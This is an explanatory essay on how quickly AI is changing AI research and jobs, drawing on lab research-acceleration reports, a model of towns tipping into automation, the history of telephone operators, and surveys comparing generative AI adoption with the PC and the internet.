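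Sceptics see much less novelty, since engineers have long used machine tools to make machine tools and computers to design computer chips. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025. It describes some observers who regard AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools, and others who expect full automation and a rapid acceleration. These observers disagree about how strong the feedback is, and two leading developers have since published evidence on it.

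OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers the company's own researchers. In October, agents given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours completed an estimated 46% of them without help, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the company still described humans as central to AI development.

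Doubling the success rate in seven months is fast, but it does not double the speed of research. If a project is half human work and half waiting for training runs, and agents instantly do 46% of the human work, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.77 of its former time, so it finishes about 1.3 times as fast. Even if agents did all of the human work, the project would only finish twice as fast, unless they also found ways to learn more from each run. The real gain could be smaller because people have to check the work and repair failures, and because researchers choose which tasks to hand over.

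A month earlier, Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. Some components were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. AI wrote most of the company's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed this model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

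On 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is compatible with the October finding that humans remained involved. But calling it a major factor is harder to reconcile with the finding of no significant acceleration. The effect may have grown in the intervening weeks, or Kavukcuoglu, whose company had new products, may have described it more generously than the safety report did. A faster release schedule doesn't show which explanation is right, because a lab can release models more often without improving them any faster.

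The October report is better evidence than the interview because it addresses overall speed directly. OpenAI's figures are compatible with it, since agents can take over a growing share of individual tasks while computing power, experiments and human decisions still limit overall speed. Progress could still accelerate later if agents became able to handle the tasks that now limit it.

Early in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended tasks, which is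 a reason to doubt his inference from mathematics to other fields.

In the debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. Expert-level ability and the automation of all work are different milestones, so Patel's and Erdil's forecasts are closer than the dates suggest. If Patel's forecast came true, it would still refute the view of AI as a normal technology, provided firms also deployed such systems within the decade that Narayanan and Kapoor have accepted as a test. Erdil's median falls after that decade, but 14 years would still be very fast for a technology to take over all human work.

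Faster research also speeds up only the first stage of the path from laboratory to workplace. The stronger claim is that agents will shorten the later stages too, by connecting AI to old databases, rewriting outdated software and training staff. This is plausible for offices, where much of what firms must rebuild is software and paperwork. The developers' figures provide little evidence about this, because staff at AI labs are unusually good at using AI and the labs face few of the legal constraints that slow down a hospital.

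### A model in which adoption tips

AI could also spread abruptly without any jump in capability if each firm's decision to automate made automation more attractive to others. Banerjee and Wang (2026) model this formally in *The Reverse Big Push*. The title refers to an older theory of development, in which factories become profitable only if many open together, because each factory's workers buy the others' products.

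Local service businesses that already use AI, such as law practices and design studios, can either keep their full team working alongside it or let it replace part of the team. A full team improves the service, so the firm keeps more of each dollar of sales after paying for AI. But salaries are due even when business is slow, whereas AI fees depend on the number of jobs. Keeping the full team is therefore more profitable if the market is busy enough, and otherwise the firm does better by replacing part of it.

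In the simplest version, wages are fixed and the firms' owners live elsewhere. A firm's gain from keeping its full team is:

G = κM − dK

M is the firm's annual sales, K the payroll of a full team, and d the share of the team that AI would replace. κ (kappa) is the extra share of each sales dollar that a firm keeps, after AI fees, if it has a full team. Sales depend on what other firms do:

M = outside demand + μ × average local payroll per firm

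Here μ (mu) is the share of income that residents spend on local services. When one firm cuts its payroll, its former employees spend less at other firms.

Suppose a full team costs a firm $1 million a year and AI could replace half the team. Outside clients spend $1.58 million a year at each firm, and residents spend 60% of their income on local services. AI fees take 10 cents of each sales dollar at a firm with a full team and 35 cents at an automated one, so κ is 0.25. If every firm keeps its team, each sells $1.58 million + 0.6 × $1 million = $2.18 million. If every firm automates, payroll halves and each sells $1.88 million. The table gives one firm's annual profit.

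| The firm's choice | All other firms keep their teams | All other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the full team | $962,000 | $692,000 |
| Automate half of it | $917,000 | $722,000 |

Each firm does best by copying the others, so there are two stable outcomes. Firms earn $962,000 when all have full teams and $722,000 when all automate, yet no firm in the automated town can gain by rebuilding its team alone. The tipping point is $2 million in sales, reached when 40% of firms have full teams. If the share is lower, firms that look only at current profits automate one after another, and if it is higher, they rebuild.

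No single firm has much reason to consider how its automation affects the town. If there are 100 firms and one cuts $500,000 in wages by automating, local spending falls by $300,000. That is an average of only $3,000 in lost sales per firm, including the one that automated.

Both outcomes are possible when G is positive with every team in place and negative with every firm automated. In the example, this requires AI fees to take between about 32.9 and 36.6 cents of each sales dollar at an automated firm. If this figure starts at 40 cents and falls gradually as AI needs less human help, no firm automates until it drops below 32.9 cents. Automation then becomes profitable for every firm, and if firms can reorganise every two years on average, half will have automated about 17 months later. The figure would then have to rise above 36.6 cents before any firm wanted to rebuild its team. A general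 cut in the price of AI would not trigger automation, because competitors who sell unaided AI output would pass the cut on and force the firms to lower their own prices in proportion.

Expectations can start the slide earlier. Suppose AI fees are back at 35 cents, switching is free, and firms discount the future at 10% a year and can reorganise every two years on average. In Banerjee and Wang's model, even if 70% of the town's firms still had their teams, firms would then automate if they expected others to, and rebuild teams if they expected the market to recover.

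The result depends heavily on what happens to the displaced workers. If they quickly replace 40% of their lost earnings and keep spending in the town, the automated outcome in this example is no longer stable. Earlier waves of automation created new tasks for many displaced workers, so the result holds only if that process is slow or weak this time. Money must also leave the region through AI fees or distant owners. Across a whole country, and even more so across the world, more of that money would come back as someone's income.

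The trap also requires that firms with teams gain more from an expanding market than automated firms do. If automated firms gain as much or more from extra customers, κ is zero or negative, and firms can justify cutting staff without a slump. Falling wages weaken the trap because they make teams cheaper, although they also reduce workers' spending. Differences between firms can remove the common tipping point, since some will automate early and others late.

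Lost spending alone does not create a tipping point either. Banerjee and Wang contrast their model with Falk and Tsoukalas's *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), in which automation also shrinks consumer demand but is profitable regardless of what other firms do. That model has only one outcome, so preserving human work would require a permanent tax or subsidy. Temporary support can be enough in a town with two stable outcomes. In the example, just over $30,000 a year would persuade the first firm to rebuild its team, and support could end once 40% of firms had teams.

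Banerjee and Wang show that a town can tip without irrational managers or a sudden improvement in AI. Their result is theoretical and does not establish that any real town is near a tipping point. The narrow range in the example suggests that many towns would have only one stable outcome.

### Two warnings about jobs

Amodei made the best-known forecast of a break in employment. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He did not attach a probability to the forecast, which runs until May 2030. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, so a rise to 10% would put roughly ten million more Americans out of work.

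His emphasis has moved back and forth since then, as Lichtenberg recounts. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans", which is close to Korinek's premise. His remark in May about the expanding 10% was more optimistic. In June he suggested that lasting job losses might be an intrinsic property of the technology and called for measures such as wage insurance and a universal basic income. The optimistic and pessimistic remarks are compatible if the optimistic one describes partial automation and the pessimistic ones describe what comes after it, but they imply very different advice for a young worker.

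McCrory's analysis, published in July 2026, found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. The finding counts against the claim that AI was already replacing office workers on a large scale, but it cannot refute a forecast that runs to 2030. The analysis is also an imperfect test for entry-level jobs, because official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job and so assign no occupation to graduates who have never had one.

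The economists who signed a statement in July 2026 were more cautious than Amodei. Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab organised the four-sentence statement, and more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it by its release, including 16 Nobel prize winners, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed. The signatories wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They listed large-scale job displacement as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity.

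The letter's only firm claim is that institutions "must act now" and leaders must build the incentives and safeguards to steer AI towards complementing people. Someone who puts the chance of mass displacement at 10% could sign this as readily as someone who puts it at 90%, because new institutions take years to build and the possible losses are large. The letter is therefore good evidence that many leading economists take the possibility of a sharp break seriously, but not that they consider one likely or think it has begun.

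## The view that change is slow overall and sudden in places

A third group expects the whole economy to take decades to change, but thinks individual occupations may change within a few years. Guy Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, predicts "a very long sequence of irregularly staggered occasionally-rapid transitions" rather than all jobs changing slowly at the same time.

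Berger is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009–13 and longer-lasting. He does expect a lot of disruption, with jobs disappearing in some occupations and opening in others, often with lower pay for the people who have to move. He thinks recessions will remain the main influence on total unemployment and that broad employment counts are a poor guide to AI's effects.

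He also expects more change within occupations than between them. A sudden change in how people work does not always cause a sudden loss of jobs. Software developers, for example, now work very differently, yet their share of US employment rose over the year before he wrote.

### How sudden changes add up to a slow one

In a hypothetical economy with 100 occupations of equal size, each occupation loses half its jobs over two years, and the start dates are spread evenly over 30 years. During its decline, an occupation loses 25% of its original jobs a year, which its workers would reasonably call a collapse.

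After the first two years, about 100 × 2/30 = 6.7 occupations are in decline at any time. Each accounts for 1% of the economy's original jobs, so the economy loses 6.7 × 0.25% = 1.7% of those jobs a year. Moderate hiring elsewhere could completely hide a loss of that size. Four years in, 13 occupations have started to shrink and 5% of the original jobs are gone. Researchers who measure correctly will find a sharp break if they study one of the 13, but a slow decline if they study total employment.

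The total changes a great deal if the start dates bunch together, even though nothing changes within any occupation.

| Start dates spread over | Occupations in decline at once | Original jobs lost per year, economy-wide |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 6.7 | 1.7% |
| 10 years | 20 | 5% |
| 5 years | 40 | 10% |
| No time (all start together) | 100 | 25% |

The economy loses half of its original jobs in every row, but in the lower rows far more people need new work at the same time. The peak rate of job loss across the economy is 50% divided by the number of years over which the declines begin, provided that period is at least as long as each decline. The speed of each decline does not affect this peak. If every occupation took four years to shrink instead of two, twice as many would be shrinking at once, each half as fast, and the total would still be 1.7% a year. How quickly one trade collapses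 is therefore no evidence of how quickly the whole economy is changing.

Job losses can also bunch together after a calm decade. Suppose 60 of the occupations start at even intervals over the 30 years, but 40 kinds of office work all start between years 10 and 14. The economy then loses about 1% of its original jobs a year for most of the first decade and 6% a year between years 12 and 14.

### The telephone operators

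The work of American telephone operators changed suddenly in each town but slowly across the country. In 1920, operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, a job held by about 4% of young, white, American-born working women. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up around half of its workforce.

The work of connecting calls grew faster than the number of subscribers, because each new subscriber could call everyone who already had a telephone. A network of 1,000 subscribers had about 500,000 possible pairs, and one of 10,000 had about 50 million. Mechanical switching let callers make the connection themselves by turning a dial, which sent electrical pulses to equipment at the exchange.

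The technology for dial telephones dates from 1889, but AT&T installed its first ones only in 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. Dial service reached 32% of the company's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last local operators lost their switchboards in June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, explain why replacing telephone operators with mechanical switching took about 90 years. Call switching affected almost everything AT&T did, including its equipment, prices, billing and accounting, so the company had to adapt the machine and the business to each other. Dial service was also profitable only in large markets at first, because the growing number of connections caused the most problems there. The Depression and the Second World War delayed the change too, but too briefly to account for most of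 the time it took.

Engineers spent two or three years preparing each town's exchange, then switched it over in a few minutes by cutting the wires to the old switchboard and connecting them to the new equipment. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939.

These differences in timing made it possible to measure how automation affected local jobs. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) dated the switchovers from AT&T's records and newspaper reports, then combined the dates with complete US census records from 1910 to 1940. Their main sample has 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, which usually converted all their telephones at once. By 1940, 261 of these cities had switched. For each one, they compared the change in young women's work after the switch with the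 change over the same years in cities that had not switched, adjusting for city size. Before the switch, employment had followed similar trends in both groups.

The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80% immediately after a switch and did not recover. Up to 40% of operators left the job each year, so many more women passed through it than held it at any one time. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the change may have closed off a first job for as many as 10 to 15% of the women in the most affected cohorts.

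Because women often changed their names when they married, researchers used family trees on the genealogy site FamilySearch to trace about 27,000 telephone operators from one census to the next. They compared these operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. A decade later, operators in cities that had switched to automatic exchanges were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than those elsewhere. Operators who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Those still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. These averages include many women who would have left work within the decade anyway, so they understate the harm to those who wanted a career.

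Young women who came of working age after the switch did better, and the share with jobs barely changed. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in typing and secretarial work rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8. Women in their early twenties often found secretarial jobs at similar pay, while teenagers were more likely to end up in lower-paid restaurant jobs. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not previously employed secretaries.

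The evidence that these later cohorts were unharmed is weaker than it looks. The number of operator jobs lost was about 0.7% of the number of young women in these cities, and the employment estimate has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points either way, so that estimate alone cannot rule out that every lost job left one more young woman out of work. The unusually strong growth in secretarial and restaurant jobs makes that unlikely. But in the cities that suffered most in the first years of the Depression, young women's employment fell after the switch.

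People who might have become telephone operators could become typists instead because nobody was automating typing at the same time. If AI took over telephone enquiries, typing and bookkeeping within a few years of each other, it would displace more workers at once and also shrink the neighbouring trades they would otherwise have moved into.

### Furman's argument about his own first job

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama. In October 2026 he told the news site Axios that if he had to choose between 20 of the council's staff and current AI systems, he would choose the AI, with some regret (Irwin, *AI economic research is getting really good*, 2026). He wrote in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's staff of 35 did when he ran it.

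That would remove roughly 70% of the posts. Most of the staff are temporary, and many are professors on leave, so a chair could make much of the cut in a few years by not replacing people who leave.

Furman's argument depends on the mix of tasks in each job. As a junior staffer at the council under Bill Clinton, he tracked economic data and drafted memos, reports and speeches. He thinks AI could now do 95% of that job under the direction of senior colleagues. The other 5% included fetching a new tie for the chair, Joseph Stiglitz. When Furman later chaired the council, he spent most of his time in meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress, which he says AI cannot do.

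The National Economic Council, another group of White House advisers, recruits similar people but spends much of its time running meetings and building coalitions. Furman thinks most of its junior staff are probably safer than some senior economists at his old council. If so, two offices that hire similar graduates could shrink many years apart, and an exposure score for economists would not show the difference.

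By his own account, the reaction was mostly negative, including among friends and former colleagues. Some critics said the chair would be easier to replace than the staff. He replied that the chair's work is mainly dealing with people. Irwin (2026) collected other objections in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under Joe Biden, stressed the skill of reading the room. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who once worked for Furman, asked in effect where senior economists would come from if nobody trained junior ones. Casey Mulligan, chief economist at the US health department, said he had built AI tools at two federal offices and then needed more economists, because faster research increased the demand for it.

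Sahm developed her criticism in a Bloomberg column, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026). She argues that the council's most valuable work is stopping bad ideas. In the 1960s the economist Kenneth Arrow, then on its staff, wrote a memo against using atomic bombs to widen the Panama Canal. In Sahm's experience, economists on loan from elsewhere object more often than political appointees because they have less to lose, and newcomers are often the first to notice problems.

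In his reply, Furman distinguishes whether AI could reproduce the council's past work from whether it should replace the people who did it. He stands by his answer to the first question but calls the second more important. This answers Bernstein's objection, since Furman would keep people for the meetings, but it does not answer Mulligan's, because Furman assumes the council would produce the same amount of work as before.

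Mulligan described offices that actually used the tools, but there were only two, and he built the tools himself. Stenlund (2026), in *Ekonomerna räknade på AI:s påverkan*, relays Financial Times accounts that AI has reduced the need for economists in universities, government agencies and companies. These are testimonies rather than counts, so it remains unclear which outcome is more common.

### What could make the start dates bunch

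AT&T had to install equipment one exchange at a time, but a developer can replace a language model in a data centre overnight. Translators, accountants and lawyers all get the new version the next morning, so an improvement in reliability could make automation worthwhile in many occupations at once.

Common software could have a similar effect. Offices in very different industries use the same few word processors, spreadsheets and email programs, so a supplier that builds an AI agent into one of them saves all its customers much of the installation work. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* presents a model in which automation splits a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, but can widen the job when operating the machine requires knowledge the worker already has. If the model is right, a standard way of connecting AI to office software could split many kinds of job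 in the same period.

A job can also change suddenly after earlier advances in AI have had little visible effect on it. *Workflows and Automation* models jobs in which doing one task makes a worker better at the others. For example, an insurance clerk spends two hours reading a claim, one hour deciding it and one hour explaining the decision to the customer. If AI reads the claim, the clerk no longer knows the case and needs three hours to decide it, so the firm gains nothing. If a later model can also make the decision, the clerk's time falls from four hours to one. Automating the last few linked tasks has a much larger effect than automating the first few. A new model that can do the missing task in a dozen occupations could therefore cause all of them to start declining at the same time.

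Economists disagree about how likely this is. Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* quotes the forecast "I don't think it's going to be decades this time" and describes Erik Brynjolfsson as more confident than most economists about AI's impact. It also reports that many economists dismiss Silicon Valley's fastest forecasts and worry more about how painful the transition will be.

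### What could keep them apart

The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu wrote a book about the obstacles, *Messy Jobs: The Work That AI Cannot Reach* (2026). In a passage quoted in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, they describe most jobs as bundles of tasks that have to be done together. The effect of AI then depends on how much it costs to separate those tasks.

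Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* distinguishes weak bundles of tasks from strong ones. In a weak bundle, a firm can cheaply hand one task to AI, leaving the worker with a narrower role. In a strong bundle, separating the tasks costs too much, so AI helps the worker without replacing them. According to Briefly's *AI threatens jobs that can be 'unbundled'*, a bundle is strong when one person must accept liability for all the tasks, when doing one task improves performance at another, or when all the tasks require the same background knowledge. Garicano's standard example of a strong bundle is radiology, where Hinton's forecast failed.

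This theory predicts staggered change because separating a job's tasks costs more in some occupations than in others. In a talk summarised by Princeton, Garicano said that the price of clean, easily checked tasks collapses once AI is good enough, unless growing demand, regulation or a preference for human service protects the job. An occupation made up of such tasks could shrink quickly, while one whose tasks are costly to separate could keep its staff.

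Strong bundles of tasks may weaken, however. Garicano illustrates how much coordination specialization can require with an imaginary historian who studies only 13 May 1775 and must constantly consult the specialists on 12 and 14 May. Coy, in *May Your Job Be Messy*, points out that coordinating with an AI collaborator takes almost no effort, which weakens one of the reasons for keeping tasks together. An unpredictable job is not guaranteed to be safe either. Garicano gives the examples of shop greeters and receptionists, who never know what the next visitor will want.

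Regulation and liability separate the dates more reliably because they differ by profession and place. AT&T needed local regulators' approval as it prepared exchanges for dial service. Similarly, a rule that lets software draft contracts does not let it prescribe drugs, and a hospital's insurer may refuse a risk that an advertising agency readily accepts.

The disagreement about timing is therefore largely about which obstacle matters most. If firms are mainly waiting for models to make fewer mistakes, a better model could remove that obstacle for all of them. If they are waiting for new laws, insurance terms and working practices, the obstacles differ by industry, and each industry will clear them at its own pace.

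The number of occupations in steep decline at the same time would be a more direct test than total employment. In the 30-year example, that number stays close to seven in a hundred even as the list of occupations changes. A rise to 20 would mean that declines were starting three times as often, and it could appear well before the difference was visible in total employment, which recessions and new hiring also affect.

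## How fast generative AI has spread compared with computers and the internet

AI can change many occupations at once only if people in those occupations use it. Use has grown fast. In May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. The internet took about seven years from its commercial opening to reach 60%. These figures include anyone who uses the technology at all, so they don't measure how much work people do with it.

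### The comparison with the PC

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares technologies using similar survey questions about each. In 1984 the US government's monthly household survey began to ask "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" Bick and colleagues asked "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", along with a similar question about use outside work. They put these questions to more than 10,000 people in August and November 2024 through the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey that copies the structure of the government's.

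The respondents belong to a commercial online panel and might be keener on technology than most people. Bick and colleagues weighted the answers to match the government survey's population and checked them against a Pew Research Center survey that sampled postal addresses and included people without internet access. Pew found that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024, compared with 29% in the online survey later that year, so the panel does not seem badly skewed.

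Bick and colleagues measure each technology's spread from its first mass-market product. They chose the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995 and ChatGPT in November 2022. They made these choices partly by asking ChatGPT. The PC's spread would look four years slower if measured from 1977, when the Apple II and two other popular computers came out.

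| | Generative AI in 2024 (year 2) | PC in 1984 (year 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used it for their job | 27% | 25% |
| Adults who used it outside work | 34% | 5% |
| Adults who used it at all | 40% | 20% |

The internet had also reached about 20% of people in its second year. Bick and colleagues concluded that generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC, and had spread overall faster than either the PC or the internet.

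Bick and colleagues later found that they had undercounted users. Their survey had first asked whether people had heard of generative AI, and those who said no skipped the remaining questions. In August 2025 they randomly gave some respondents this version and asked others about their use first. Of those asked first whether they had heard of generative AI, 80% said yes, compared with 88% of those asked about their use first. Some people may have guessed that saying no would shorten the survey.

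Correcting for the order of two survey questions raised the 2024 figures by five or six percentage points, to 45% of adults. That was more than the original two-point gap between the technologies, so the later version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, published in *Management Science*, concludes that generative AI spread faster than the PC at work too.

### Growth since 2024

The share of adults using generative AI grew from 45% in August 2024 to 62% in May 2026, and the share of workers using it at work grew from 33% to 45%, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The 2024 figures are corrected, so comparing 62% with the original 40% overstates the growth.

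In the 21 months from ChatGPT's release to August 2024, use of generative AI rose from almost nothing to 45% of adults. In the next 21 months, to May 2026, it rose by another 17 percentage points, or nearly 10 points a year. The internet gained about 8 points a year as it went from 20% in its second year to 60% in its seventh. Since 2024, generative AI has therefore spread only slightly faster than the internet did at a similar stage, and most of its lead comes from its first two years.

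### Widespread but shallow

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same survey to examine which parts of their jobs people use AI for. It draws on O*NET, a government-sponsored database that lists about 2,000 work activities and rates their importance in each occupation. The survey showed each worker the ten most important activities in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones AI regularly helped with. Nearly 14,000 workers answered between August 2025 and May 2026.

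| Share of workers who use generative AI | Occupations above this share | Tasks above this share |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | More than 80% | More than 40% |
| 50% | 40% | Less than 3% |
| 70% | 16% | None |

Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow". An occupation's rate includes everyone who uses AI for any part of the job, while a task's rate includes only those who use it for that task. About 87% of computer and information research scientists use AI, for example, but the task with the highest rate, reading documents to gather technical information, reaches only 61%. In the occupations that use AI most, nearly everyone uses it for something, but people in the same occupation use it for different things.

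Workers who do the same task also differ greatly in whether they use AI for it. The task explains only about 11% of this variation. Allowing for each worker's general tendency to use AI raises the share explained to 44%, and age, sex, race and education account for very little of the increase.

Bick and colleagues suggest that learning explains part of the difference. Someone who has worked out how to use AI for one task can apply it to others with less effort. Users with at least six months' experience used AI for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, after adjustment for occupation and other characteristics. That may be because keener people started earlier, so the researchers also looked at the mix of tasks in each worker's job. Workers were more likely to use AI for a given task if their other tasks were ones that many people use AI for. This is better evidence of learning, provided that keen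 users had not chosen jobs with a more suitable mix of tasks.

If learning matters this much, beginners should use AI more as they gain experience, even if the models don't improve. Yet the average time users spend with AI at work has stayed flat since November 2024. New users keep joining, though, and they use AI for fewer tasks, which could hide an increase among experienced users.

Gallup polls show that AI use at work has become more intensive. In August 2025, 45% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 10% used it daily, Kemp reports in *AI Use at Work Rises*. A year later, the figures were 53% and 16%, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. The share of users who used AI daily therefore rose from 22% to 30%.

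Firms' use of AI is also broad but limited. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57% of firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The survey asked about 15 functions, including finance, customer service and research.

### Why the surveys disagree

Published adoption rates for late 2025 range from 18% to 78%. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compares the Real-Time Population Survey with two surveys of businesses. The Census Bureau's survey covers firms of all sizes, while the Atlanta Federal Reserve's Survey of Business Uncertainty polls senior executives.

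| Survey | Date | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | December 2025 | 18% | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | 41% | Workers who use generative AI for their job |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | 54% | Share of the workforce at firms that use language models |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | 78% | Share of the workforce at firms that use any AI |

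Firm size accounts for some of the gap. The Census Bureau's headline rate counts every firm equally, and about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with at least 250 employees are the most likely to use AI, and they employ 56% of workers despite making up less than 1% of all firms.

These differences seem to explain less than a quarter of the gap between the two business surveys, though Allen thinks they explain a considerable share. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights the Census Bureau's answers by employment, the rate rises from 18% to 32%, still far below the other survey's 78%. The remaining gap probably reflects who answers and what they count as using AI. Executives may know more about what their firm does, but they may also feel pressure to say that it uses AI.

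The 32% figure is also hard to reconcile with the 41% of workers who say they use generative AI. If every firm with at least one user reported using AI, the share of workers at such firms would be at least as high as the share who use it themselves. Either the online survey overstates use, or many people use chatbots at firms that do not report using AI. Some evidence supports the second explanation. The Census Bureau paper found that workers sometimes use AI without any formal adoption by their firm. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 52% of employees told Gallup they used AI in their role, but only 47% said their organisation had integrated it, and one in five did not know whether it had.

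A change in a survey's wording can create an apparent break in the trend. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began to ask about "any business function", as the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains. Allen's figures imply a rate of just under 10% in September 2025 on the old question and about 18% in December on the new one, so someone who missed the change would think adoption had nearly doubled in three months.

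Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the rate on the new question has since risen to 25.0%. That is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier.

### Hours of use and time saved

The share of working time spent with AI is much smaller than the share of people who use it. Bick and colleagues first estimated that American workers used generative AI during 1% to 5% of all working hours in late 2024, and later widened the range to 1% to 7%. Estimates from the later surveys that Meng and Chen cite fall within that range.

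Bick and colleagues also asked users how many extra hours they would have needed to do the previous week's work without AI. The average answer amounted to 5.4% of users' working time, or just over two hours in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including nonusers, the saving was 1.4%, or about 34 minutes a week. They estimated that this could raise productivity by 1.1%.

These estimates depend on people's guesses about how long their work would otherwise have taken. Saving time raises output only if people use that time to produce more. The comparison with the PC is based on yes-or-no questions, so we cannot tell from it whether office workers in 1984 relied on their computers more or less than people now rely on chatbots.

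### Evidence from other countries

*How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, includes a survey of senior executives in seven countries from May to July 2026. American firms report the highest adoption, and Mexican and South African firms the lowest. Executives expect the gaps to narrow, but for now American figures are a poor guide to how far AI has spread elsewhere.

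In most of the seven countries, firms expected to use generative AI less and other kinds of AI more. American, British and German firms forecast the largest falls in generative AI use. Such falls would be surprising for a technology that is spreading rapidly, but the forecasts are weak evidence, especially since American firms in the Census Bureau's survey have recently adopted AI faster than they predicted.

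Workers' use of AI seems to be more alike across countries than firms' use. Bick and colleagues found that their American results resembled those of a Danish survey on ChatGPT by age, education and sex, and in the occupations that both covered. They also cite a 2024 survey of German workers in which, as in the United States, exposure scores only moderately predicted which occupations used AI.

### What a fast start can tell us

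How quickly people adopt a technology depends on what it costs to try as well as on how much it can do. In the early 1980s home computers were expensive, and the first internet users needed a modem and a subscription. By 2022 about 97% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access and could try ChatGPT for free.

The 2024 comparison fits this explanation. Generative AI's lead over the PC was 29 percentage points outside work, where people had to buy their own computers, but only two points at work, where employers usually paid for them. The later correction widens both gaps, but the gap outside work remains larger.

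Decades of investment in computers and networks helped generative AI spread quickly. Younger, better-educated and better-paid workers were the first to adopt both computers and generative AI, in broadly similar occupations and industries. Office administration is an exception, because secretaries took up the PC early but many administrative workers now use AI less than exposure scores predict. These similarities do not prove that firms with more computing equipment adopt AI sooner, because education or the type of work could explain both.

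If generative AI spread quickly because earlier technologies had prepared the way, its speed supports the case for continuity at least as well as the case for a break. A fast S-curve also has no more of a threshold than a slow one. But people who expect a break can fairly reply that the reason for the speed makes little difference to those who have to adapt. Computers took 22 years to reach 70% of adults, which gave schools and employers time to adjust, whereas generative AI reached 62% in under four years.

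This reply is strongest where people can change how they work without asking anyone. For example, 71% of special education teachers use AI, while exposure scores predict 39%. Bick and colleagues suggest that autonomy helps explain high use in jobs like this. Among medical secretaries, 17% use AI, while the scores predict 61%. A free chatbot does not remove the obstacles that Bick and colleagues suggest may hold back use in such jobs, which include privacy rules, fixed procedures and limited technical skills.

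Falling prices could still lead people to use AI more intensively. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. This is an extreme case, as the average rate would give about a 47-fold fall over 18 months.

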